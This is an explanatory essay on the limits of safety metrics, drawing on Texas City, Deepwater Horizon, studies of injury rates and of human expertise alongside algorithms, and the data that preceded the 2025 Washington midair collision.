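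Both investigations began with an explosion and looked backwards, which makes warning signs easier to find. The recorded rise in leaks might partly reflect better reporting, and three refineries ranked even lower on mechanical availability. *Complexity for complexity* (Ale and Slater, 2023) discusses the "denominator problem", which is that investigators cannot judge a warning sign without knowing how often it occurs when no accident follows. If overdue repairs preceded 80 percent of explosions but were also present on 80 percent of uneventful days, an explosion would be no more likely when repairs were overdue. Several separate measures deteriorated together at Texas City, so better reporting is unlikely to explain them all. But data from one refinery cannot show how often the same combination occurs elsewhere without an accident.

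The workplace regulator, OSHA, had a similar problem. It concentrated on sites with high injury rates, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes drew attention away from rarer catastrophes. If OSHA chose inspections using a machine-learning model that predicted injuries, like the one Johnson and colleagues studied, it could easily overlook a refinery with a good injury record.

### Deepwater Horizon

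On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico caused an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig that killed 11 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reproduces BP's summary of its 2009 safety figures for the Gulf. The summary lists no deaths and very few injuries that kept anyone off work. Its entries for overdue inspections and tests, and for completed assessments of major accident risk, contain no numbers. It has no entry for well kicks, which are unplanned flows of fluid into a well that can lead to a blowout.

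Transocean, which owned the rig, based a fifth of its senior managers' bonuses on safety, measured by injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects. For 2010, the year of the explosion, the formula gave a safety payout of 115 percent. Directors cut this to 67 percent because of the deaths, but the company still called 2010 its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, the executives donated their safety bonuses to the victims' families.

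Seven months before the blowout, Transocean's president complained in an email that the company's supposed leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

The usual American measure is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). It counts work-related injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid or affect a person's ability to work:

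TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours represent about 100 people working full time for a year. A death counts the same as a cut that needs four stitches.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues analysed 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies. They give the total as 3.26 trillion hours worked, which is almost certainly a mistake, because it would require about 109 million full-time workers. They fitted statistical models to each company's history and tested how well the models predicted its total recordable incident rate (TRIR). Between 96 and 98 percent of the variation in the rate was random, and useful prediction required at least 100 months of data.

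Injuries have causes, but a single company has too few injuries for its rate to be stable. A company that averages one injury per 200,000 hours worked has a 37 percent chance of recording none in the next 200,000 hours, a 37 percent chance of recording one and a 26 percent chance of recording more, even if its safety does not change.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. A company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.4, and one with 24 injuries in six million hours has a TRIR of 0.8. The difference could easily be chance, because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and from 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 300 million hours to report a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05. A client who chooses between contractors on last year's rates, or a board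 that bases bonuses on them, is mostly rewarding luck.

The researchers also found no association between TRIR and deaths, and concluded that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons, but the study is weak evidence for that conclusion. If 96 percent of the variation in a rate is chance, its correlation with anything else can't be much above 0.2, even if the same hazards cause injuries and deaths. Deaths are rarer still, so chance variation in their number would weaken the correlation further. The study is still strong evidence against using a company's injury rate to track its risk of fatal accidents.

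### When counting hides bad news

Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, argue that low incident counts can accompany greater danger. They cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which lower incident rates went with higher death rates (a correlation of −0.82). They also cite evidence that passengers face a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents.

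Under-reporting could explain both results, since an employer can overlook a sprain far more easily than a death. In that case, the findings show that a low number of reported accidents can be a bad sign, but not that minor and fatal accidents have different causes, because the true number of minor accidents might still rise and fall with deaths.

Rewards for low counts discourage reporting, but requiring more reports does not necessarily help. Transocean's workers had to submit a card every day describing something safe or unsafe they had observed. Some crew members on the Deepwater Horizon hesitated because they feared a card could get someone disciplined. The daily quota also produced unnecessary observations that diluted the serious ones. The crew said safety meetings focused on the number of cards rather than their content.

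Dekker and Pitzer list several companies that had good safety figures before a disaster, including BP and the railway whose oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. This list has the denominator problem too, because it leaves out companies with equally good figures and no disaster. It does show that a company with a low injury rate can still have a disaster.

René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, gave a different reason for doubting incident reports in *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001). As an industry removes the obvious causes of accidents, the remaining causes tend to be combinations of ordinary events, none of which could cause even a serious incident alone. Reports then become less useful for predicting disasters, however many reports people file. If an accident requires three out of 1,000 common deviations to coincide, about 166 million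 combinations are possible, and even a database with millions of reports would contain no example of most of them.

This argument applies better to modern airlines than to the Texas City refinery. Twenty-three workers had died there in the 30 years before the explosion, and the liquid in its tower had repeatedly risen above the measurable level. These incidents were informative, but BP did not use them.

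### Indicators for a particular hazard

Engineers can respond to these objections by counting small failures that could lead to a particular disaster. They begin with an event such as an overfilled tower and list the barriers that should prevent it or limit the harm, such as a level alarm, an automatic shut-off and a system for burning off escaping vapour. They then measure the condition of each barrier, using figures such as failed alarm tests, overdue repairs, startups that exceed the safe level and losses of containment. The Norwegian oil company Statoil, now Equinor, used diagrams based on this approach to track its barriers against major accidents.

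A simple calculation shows why barrier data can be more informative than injuries. For a tower with an alarm and an automatic shut-off:

releases per year = dangerous rises in level per year × P(alarm fails) × P(shut-off fails | alarm fails)

If the level rises dangerously once every two years, the alarm fails one time in ten, and the shut-off fails one time in 100, the plant should have a release about once in 2,000 years. If the shut-off then fails five of its next 50 tests, the best estimate of its failure rate becomes one in ten, and the expected interval between releases falls to 200 years. The injury rate would probably not change. An estimate from 50 tests has a wide margin of error, but five failures are enough to show that something is wrong with a device that should fail one time in 100.

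The last term is the hardest to estimate because poor maintenance can disable both barriers at once. The Texas City tower had no automatic shut-off, and its level indicator and high-level alarm failed on the same day.

The oil industry still uses a pyramid for these indicators, with major releases of hazardous material at the top and smaller releases and weaknesses in barriers below. This is a more reasonable use of Heinrich's idea, because a small leak and a large one can come from the same corroded pipe. But it is still an assumption that small leaks come from the pipes most likely to cause a disaster.

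Managers can also manipulate process indicators. Consultants at Texas City described a "check the box" mentality, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff had ticked off critical startup steps without completing them. A bonus for closing safety actions on time would encourage people to close them, but not necessarily to fix the equipment. Independent inspectors could check whether the figures were accurate by examining a random sample of repairs recorded as complete.

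### Testing whether the indicators predict accidents

The disasters at Texas City and in the Gulf are good reasons to watch process indicators, but they do not show how well those indicators predict accidents. A proper test would involve recording the indicators at many plants and comparing them with each plant's later accidents.

Such a test needs a great deal of data. Suppose one group of plants has well-maintained barriers and one serious release per 100 plant-years, while an equally large group has poor barriers and two. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need nearly 70 serious releases across both groups. Collecting that many would take about 4,500 plant-years, or 45 years of records from 100 plants. Ten years of data from the same 100 plants would include only about 15 serious releases, and developers training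 a machine-learning model on that data would have to set some of them aside for testing.

Construction companies have more frequent serious accidents to study. Some now use high-energy control assessments, in which observers look for hazards powerful enough to kill, such as a suspended load or a deep trench, and record the share that have an effective control. This yields many observations without waiting for anyone to get hurt. The *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report* (Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues, 2025) covers these assessments and statistical tests of alternatives to the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). Even if the assessments predict deaths on building sites, refineries would need their own evidence, because a trench support and a level alarm fail in different ways.

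Refineries could get results sooner by testing whether barrier indicators predict moderate losses of containment, which are much more common than explosions. Texas City recorded 607 losses of containment of all sizes in a year. Companies would need to pool their data, use the same definitions and look for leaks without relying on staff reports. They would also need to record the size and cause of each leak, so that researchers could check whether the indicators also predicted the larger ones.

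## What workers know that the data do not

Even a refinery that recorded every leak and every failed alarm test would leave out much of what its operators know. This missing knowledge, often grouped under the word "tacit", is of several kinds, and an organisation needs different methods to capture them.

### Four kinds of unrecorded knowledge

Some skill cannot be put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966. He noted that people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Similarly, an experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs have changed much. If a developer asked the nurse to list the cues, the list would be incomplete, because the nurse is not aware of all of them.

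Other knowledge is easy to state, but nobody has recorded it. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and an emergency doctor can ask whether a patient takes them. But they are not among the inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which emergency doctors use to assess bleeding in the stomach or bowel. As Alur, Laine and colleagues point out in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), the patient's health record may not mention them either, for example if the patient has rarely seen a doctor.

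Written procedures also differ from the way people do the work. The anthropologist Julian Orr studied photocopier technicians and found that they diagnosed difficult faults by improvising and by telling one another "war stories" about earlier repairs. As Li and Zhao explain in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026), these stories preserved cases that the official documentation left out. Suppose the manual lists a part to replace when a certain fault code appears, but in damp rooms the code usually has another cause. A program that had only the manual would recommend the wrong repair in those cases, while a technician who had heard a colleague's story about the problem would check the room first.

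Finally, an organisation can forget why it has a rule or safeguard. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed or injured several patients in the 1980s. According to an investigation by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, an earlier machine, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks to prevent dangerous doses. The manufacturer left out the interlocks in the Therac-25 and relied on software. The Therac-20 had some of the same software faults, but its interlocks had kept them from hurting anyone. An analyst with only the Therac-20's injury records would have seen no sign that it needed the interlocks.

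Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying "checklists are written in blood". People who never heard about the accident behind a step may start to skip that step, and usually nothing happens when they do. Long-serving staff often remember the reason for it, but they eventually leave. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) call this loss of experience "corporate amnesia" in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

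### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that a formula lacks. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows the man has just broken his leg should overrule the prediction. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, the case is clear because a broken leg is objective, easy to establish and strongly linked to staying at home.

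Developers could add broken legs to the formula's inputs, but so few people in the data would have one that the developers could not estimate its effect well. They would also have to think of every other rare event that keeps people at home.

A model can look accurate even when it lacks an important fact. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients with stomach bleeding a 10 percent risk of severe bleeding, and ten of them go on to bleed severely. The model is perfectly calibrated for these patients as a whole. But six of the ten are among the 20 patients who take blood thinners, and four are among the other 80, so the risk is 30 percent for those on blood thinners and 5 percent for the rest. A doctor who asks about medicines can tell the two groups apart.

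Meehl also warned that people see too many broken legs. He thought mental health professionals rarely had evidence as clear as a broken leg, and so could rarely justify overruling a valid formula. If a formula makes 1,000 predictions of cinema visits and gets 100 wrong, ten of them because of a broken leg, an observer who overrules only those ten reduces the errors to 90. A less careful observer might also overrule 50 other predictions on worthless hunches. About five of those 50 were wrong anyway, so this observer corrects five and spoils 45, raising the total to 130 errors. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases, and here it was wrong in 15 of 60.

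Some hospital data suggest that Meehl's warning still applies. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to check more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. As a group, they rejected 30 percent at first and 12 percent by the second year. These figures do not show which rejections were correct, and some radiologists may have had harder cases. Still, those who rejected half probably did not have that much more contrary evidence than their colleagues.

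### Testing whether people know more than the model

A doctor can be less accurate than a formula and still know something that it lacks, so comparing their accuracy does not settle the matter. A better test is whether the doctor's judgement still predicts the outcome among patients who look identical to the model. Let X stand for the model's inputs, H for the human judgement and Y for the outcome. If the judgement adds nothing to the inputs, then

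P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X)

Alur and colleagues tested this with 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute stomach or bowel bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The inputs were the nine facts used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The human judgement was the emergency doctor's decision to admit the patient or send them home. In hindsight, the study counted admission as right for patients who needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

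Doctors admitted 86 percent of the patients, but only about 42 percent had one of these outcomes. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the doctors. Sensitivity would have been almost the same, at 98 percent for the rule and 99 percent for the doctors.

The researchers then matched patients in pairs with identical inputs and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing beyond those inputs, a swap should remove errors as often as it adds them. In most of the first 1,000 pairs it made no difference, because the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors had made the same decision for both. But the swap added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. Without extra knowledge, the chance of a result this favourable to the doctors would have been about one in 18 billion. When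 the researchers used all 1,808 possible pairs, 265 of which were not exact matches, the swap added errors in 66 pairs and removed them in four.

No model limited to those nine inputs could therefore capture everything the doctors knew, though a model with access to the whole health record might capture more. The doctors' decisions could also have affected the outcomes, since a patient in hospital is more likely to get urgent treatment. This is less of a concern because a separate specialist usually decided on that treatment and the researchers counted patients who had to come back.

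The extra knowledge did not improve predictions much. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups. Within these groups, simple decision trees could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients, but the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes. However, when the researchers added those decisions to the predictions for 724 patients set aside for testing, the mean squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

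#### Skill or missing facts

The triage study cannot show whether the doctors had asked a useful question or were better at reading the same signs. Studies of radiologists help to separate these explanations. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. Neither the radiologists nor the algorithms were consistently better at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. All eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 cases. Among these patients, the radiologists correctly cleared 19 to 48 percent of those without a collapse but missed 7 to 27 percent of the real collapses.

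These three radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the images and not from knowing the patients. That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the correct answer for each X-ray was the majority vote of five other radiologists, whose habits the three may have shared. The algorithms might also have cleared some of these patients if their developers had set a higher threshold for reporting a collapse.

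Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the value of missing facts by having 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, with both or with neither. In one part of the experiment, described in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), 159 radiologists each read 60 X-rays, 15 under each condition.

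The clinical history, which included the treating doctor's reasons for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI did not use this history. Its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, although it was more accurate than 78 percent of them. Hospitals record much of the information in the history, but privacy law and practical obstacles make it hard for developers to obtain. The radiologists' advantage could shrink if developers got access to it.

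#### From predictions to actions

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to student advisers at Georgia State University, who had an algorithm that flagged students at risk of failing. They estimated that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

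Schechtman and colleagues stress that an intervention can pass this test even if no expertise went into it. If advisers recommended career counselling mainly to motivated students, who would have done well anyway, the recommendation would predict success without causing it.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers received an algorithm's risk scores. Outcomes improved, and the workers used information other than the scores to choose which cases to investigate. The improvement did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores.

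### When extra information changes nothing

A person's information helps with a decision only if it changes what someone does. Suppose that failing to treat a sick patient is five times as bad as treating a healthy one. A hospital should treat anyone whose chance of being sick is above one in six. A model estimates a patient's chance at 30 percent, and a doctor's examination will move it to either 40 or 20 percent, with equal probability. The examination improves the prediction, but the hospital should treat the patient either way.

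The examination would be useful if it could move the risk to 50 or 10 percent instead. At 10 percent, treating has an expected loss of 0.9 (a 90 percent chance of treating a healthy patient), and not treating has an expected loss of 0.5 (a 10 percent chance of an error five times as bad). The examination therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.4 half of the time, or by 0.2 per patient on average.

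*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves the general rule that the value of consulting a person equals the average saving from the decisions that the person's answer would change. The paper then estimates this value for five radiologists reading 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, which gives 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When both kinds of error were equally bad, a radiologist's reading tended to be worth more on the X-rays where it added more information (an average correlation of 0.48). When false alarms were five times as bad as missed cases, the reading was worth nothing on any X-ray in 18 of the 25 combinations.

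This result suggests that a hospital may waste much of its doctors' time if it sends them the cases where they disagree most with the model. When false alarms were treated as five times as bad, about 97 percent of the strongest disagreements had no effect on the best action.

Emergency triage probably has a similar problem. Clinical guidelines call for decision rules that catch at least 99 percent of patients who need hospital care. Under that standard, a doctor's impression that a patient is fairly safe will often be too weak to justify sending the patient home.

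### When a group learns the wrong lesson

Local knowledge can also be wrong, and a whole group can share the mistake. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, after rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets on a cold morning. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how they came to accept this damage, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". They analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and saw the next shuttle return safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement.

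The engineers had real experience, but too little to judge the risk. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission, and the 24 successful flights before it were consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 12 percent per flight. A model trained on those flights would have had the same problem, because every flight with damaged O-rings had ended safely.

Kroll and colleagues note that some staff across NASA and its contractors knew how the seals on Challenger's boosters could fail. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying in the cold. They could not prove the danger from the limited data they had, and their managers overruled them. Organisations often receive such warnings and reject them, as happened with changes that controllers proposed before the 2025 midair collision near Washington.

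A useful workaround and a dangerous one can look alike to the people who use them, so local knowledge deserves more trust when people get quick and clear feedback on whether they are right. The photocopier technicians Orr studied departed from the manual, but they soon found out whether a repair had worked because the machine either ran or didn't. Operators at BP's Texas City refinery repeatedly let a tower fill beyond the range of its level transmitter. This so rarely led to disaster that years of experience taught them little about the danger.

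Even a good workaround can hide a problem. Li and Zhao cite research on hospital staff who solved problems on the spot. Their fixes kept the work going, but the causes remained and the hospital did not learn from them.

### Capturing what people know

Unrecorded facts are the easiest to capture. A hospital that wants its model to account for blood thinners can add a question to the admission form. An airline can note beside a checklist step which accident led to it, so that future managers know why the step is there.

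Skill is harder to capture because experts cannot fully describe it when asked directly, so psychologists and engineers have developed indirect methods. In the repertory grid, which George Kelly introduced in 1955, an interviewer presents three examples and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. A plant operator comparing three startups might say that two felt sluggish, which would give engineers something to measure. In the critical decision method, the interviewer takes an expert back through an unusual incident and asks what they noticed and considered at each point. The method is a form of cognitive task analysis, which tries to identify the cues and reasoning behind skilled work.

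Li and Zhao propose a related method for finding the limits of a written rule. They compare a case where the rule worked with one where it failed, and look for the fact that made the difference. For example, a company tells staff to show sympathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. The rule fails with a customer who only wants to know the size of a refund. The difference is what the customer needs, and software that cannot establish this should hand the case to a person. That instruction is more useful than "send complex cases to a human". Li and Zhao have not yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

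#### Language models

Some researchers now use language models to interview employees, while others ask a model to infer experts' methods from what they do. Cho and colleagues tried the second approach with maths tutoring. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model 320 short conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake, with replies from both a novice and an expert tutor, and asked it to describe how the experts thought. They compared its description with a three-step guide that other researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

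In the main experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths wrote replies to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and caring they were. The table shows how far, on average, the novices' scores fell below the experts'.

| Guidance given to novices | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Guide based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's description, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
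| GPT-4o's description, based on the conversations | −0.09 |

The description based on the conversations worked best, so the improvement came from the experts' behaviour and not just from GPT-4o's general knowledge of teaching. Most of its advantage over the interview guide came from more caring replies. The description told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview guide listed encouragement as only one of many options, perhaps because the experts encouraged pupils without thinking about it.

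The paper's title is too broad for this evidence, because the model beat a single guide based on four people's accounts. The researchers did compare GPT-4o's scores with human tutors' scores and repeated the analysis with other models.

It is also unclear how well the method would work in a hospital or a plant. A transcript of an online lesson contains almost everything the tutor saw, but a health record omits some of what a nurse sees at the bedside. A language model might learn from enough records when nurses call a doctor, but not that a patient's skin colour prompted the call. The same limit applies to models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

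#### Keeping people willing to talk

Orr's technicians told their stories to colleagues. A company that wants software to use such stories has to store them, often with the date, the action and the result, which may let a manager identify who made a mistake. Li and Zhao argue that permanent, attributable records can make people less candid about failures, adding to the fear that already keeps incidents out of reporting systems. They draw on earlier research into why employees stay silent, but have no measurements of the size of the effect.

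Managers could also find it hard to tell if workers had become less candid. As with failure-free tests, a run of 300 cases with no new kind of exception suggests that such exceptions are rare. But managers would see the same run if workers had stopped reporting exceptions, and could conclude that the rule was complete.

Li and Zhao suggest that organisations consider storing the original stories separately from the lessons drawn from them, and keeping both away from disciplinary records. Removing names would also help, but sometimes the identifying detail is part of the lesson. If a valve sticks only when one operator covers two units at night, the record needs to include that, and everyone at the plant will know who the operator was.

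## The safety data before the 2025 Washington midair collision

Recording what workers know prevents accidents only if somebody acts on it. From 2013, air traffic controllers at Reagan National Airport in Washington argued for moving a helicopter route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided there. All 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes a danger that was visible in several sets of data before the accident.

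### How the aircraft collided

Helicopters on Route 4 followed the east bank of the Potomac at no more than 200 feet. Planes landing on runway 33 crossed the same bank shortly before touchdown. A helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a plane on the normal glide path, and the gap would shrink if it flew further out over the river. Permitted errors in the helicopter's altimeter system could eliminate the gap. The NTSB thinks the accident helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew believed they were below the limit when they hit the jet at about 278 feet.

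The jet had been heading for runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet when the two aircraft were about 6.5 nautical miles apart, but poor radio reception kept the helicopter crew from hearing the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor pilot reported the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of traffic they can see and no minimum distance applies. Five planes were approaching in the dark, and the instructor probably picked out the wrong one. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller checked again and told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked the instruction.

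One controller was handling both planes and helicopters. According to Homendy, 12 aircraft were on that controller's frequencies about 90 seconds before the collision. A separate helicopter controller would have taken five of them, and the tower had enough staff on duty to provide one.

### What each source recorded

Price (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters near the airport conflicted with later ones. The NTSB therefore set up a group, which Price chaired, to document what each data source covered and who had used it.

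| Source | What it counted | Period | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | Close calls between planes and helicopters | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 a year |
| Voluntary reports by controllers | Close calls between planes and helicopters | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 a year |
| Mandatory reports by controllers | Close calls between planes and helicopters | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 a year |
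| NASA's ASRS | Close calls between planes and helicopters | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 a year |
| Army near-miss reports | Near misses near the airport | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision-avoidance signals received on the ground | Instructions to pilots to avoid any other aircraft, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | 366 | 15 a month |
| ARIA, an FAA risk tool | Airliners and helicopters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 a month |
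| ARIA, closest encounters only | Airliners and helicopters within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 a month |
| PDARS, an FAA flight-track system | Planes and helicopters within 500 feet, on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 | 5.6 a month |

The two totals of 85 match by coincidence. One counts pilots' reports and the other counts encounters found in radar data over a different period, so the match does not mean that pilots reported all of the closest encounters. The NTSB's average of 5.6 encounters a month is uncertain, because 348 encounters over the 86 months between the stated dates would average 4.0 a month. An average of 5.6 would correspond to only about 62 months of data.

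ARIA's 390 encounters a month and the pilots' 18 reports a year work out to about 260 encounters per report. Most of those encounters may have given pilots nothing to report, so this ratio is not a reporting rate. In all 390, the aircraft came closer than the airport's usual separation standard of 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. But that standard did not apply when a pilot was using visual separation, and radar data do not show when pilots were using it.

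Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 cases in which pilots received collision-avoidance instructions. Of these aircraft, 56 were helicopters, nearly all belonging to police or medical operators, so the figure of 15 instructions a month is not a count of helicopter encounters either.

These differences make it impossible to calculate how many close calls went unreported, but some clearly did. Military helicopters made 79 percent of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months to January 2025. Not all of these were Army flights, but the Army's count of zero near misses is still hard to believe. Pilots in the Army brigade that flew the route filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision. They told investigators they felt comfortable raising concerns, so fear of speaking up is not an obvious explanation.

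Controllers in the tower said they were comfortable using the voluntary reporting system. But a former quality control specialist said that most losses of separation went unreported, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad".

### Where the automatic data had gaps

The jet carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which issues traffic advisories to alert pilots to nearby aircraft and resolution advisories to instruct them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. To limit nuisance warnings near the ground, TCAS gives no resolution advisories to a descending plane below 900 feet. The jet's crew therefore received only a traffic advisory, about 20 seconds before the collision.

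The same cut-off left a gap in the safety data, another case of values missing for a reason. Analysts who studied resolution advisories could see some risk several miles from the runways, but not on the last part of the approach, where the collision happened. Traffic advisories continue at lower altitudes, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record them. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories.

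Comparing airports by their rate of resolution advisories would have been falsely reassuring. Between February 2020 and February 2025, Reagan National had 13.9 advisories per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. A model that used this rate to prioritize airports would have given Reagan National a low priority.

### Who had access to the data

PSA Airlines reviewed its own pilots' reports and pooled data from other airlines, but it could not see the radar-based counts. The pilots' and controllers' unions helped review voluntary reports and did not identify an increased risk of collision. The Army did not take part in the pooled data programme or monitor flight data from its own helicopters for safety. Defence department policy required such monitoring, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it.

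Officials from the FAA's air traffic organisation acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that it had access to most of the sources in the table and still missed the risk. It used PDARS mainly to study efficiency. After the collision, an analysis of 13 months of PDARS data found that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The FAA had not previously used PDARS to check for this.

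For information supplied to the investigators, the FAA used an AI model to sort the written reports by theme. Several reports described evasive manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33.

The FAA could not have used any of these sources to predict when a collision would happen, or even to estimate its probability reliably. The charted routes dated from 1986, and about 39 years had passed without such a collision. By the earlier calculation for clean records, that history could not rule out a rate as high as one collision every 13 years. Counting close encounters could not provide a reliable estimate either, because nobody knew how often they led to a collision.

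The FAA could have found the problem without a forecast. Anyone who compared the helicopter route with the glide path would have found the 75-foot gap, and could then have seen that it was too small given the permitted altimeter error. FAA rules required an annual review of every helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce any record of those reviews for the Washington area.

### ARIA and its reviewers

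The FAA developed the Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) system with the MITRE Corporation to find dangerous encounters without waiting for someone to report them. ARIA searches radar data for aircraft within 8.33 nautical miles of each other horizontally, whatever their difference in altitude. For each pair, it repeatedly calculates an index from their current distance, predicted closest distance and closing speed. The index has a minimum of zero, and lower values mean higher potential risk. If an encounter meets a set threshold, ARIA sends a preliminary report to the FAA's quality assurance staff.

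Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA generated 874 preliminary reports for the area around the airport. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported multiple close calls in the same period. The FAA defines a near midair collision as any encounter within 500 feet that creates a possibility of collision, or any case where a crew member reports a collision hazard. Even at the lower average of four a month, PDARS would have recorded more than 100 encounters within 500 feet between June 2022 and the collision. Some of these might have met the definition, although the NTSB does not say how many were among the 874 ARIA reports.

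The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused more on whether people had followed the rules than on how much risk there had been. A helicopter may pass 300 feet from a plane without breaking any separation minimum if its pilot has the plane in sight and the controller has approved visual separation. A reviewer looking for violations could correctly find none in a hundred such encounters at the same place and miss that the route was dangerous.

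Reviewers also did not normally search the voluntary reports, where they might have learned that a pilot had been alarmed. An FAA safety manager acknowledged that reviewers could disagree about how likely a collision had been.

The classifications would also have been useless as labels for training a model to recognise near midair collisions, because none of these 874 cases was classified as one. The measured distances and closing speeds would have been more informative than the human judgements added to them.

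The FAA had a process called a barrier analysis review for finding patterns across many encounters. The agency introduced a first version in 2022 and withdrew it for revision after three months. By January 2026 it was trying out a revised version in a few areas, with no date for national use.

### The controllers' working group

In 2022 the tower controllers' helicopter working group looked at where ARIA's preliminary reports clustered and proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. One was the place where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33.

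The group formed in 2013, the year a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Its first major proposal was to move that part of Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the runway. Members told investigators that they repeated the proposal in later years and were never formally told why it was rejected. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB could not obtain any documents recording the requests or the replies, so this account relies on the members' memories.

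The manager of the FAA's charting office testified that the office received the hotspot proposal in 2023, along with proposed changes to helicopter zones. The office made the zone changes but refused to add the hotspots, because the FAA used the term "hotspot" for places on the ground and the specification for these charts did not include hotspots.

Moving the route would have put more distance between the aircraft, while marking a hotspot on the chart might only have made pilots more careful. The group named the right place, but that success should be judged alongside its other two choices, where no collision occurred. Still, its members combined radar data with their own experience to find a specific hazard, and they proposed a remedy that did not depend on pilots seeing each other.

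### Unwritten practices that added risk

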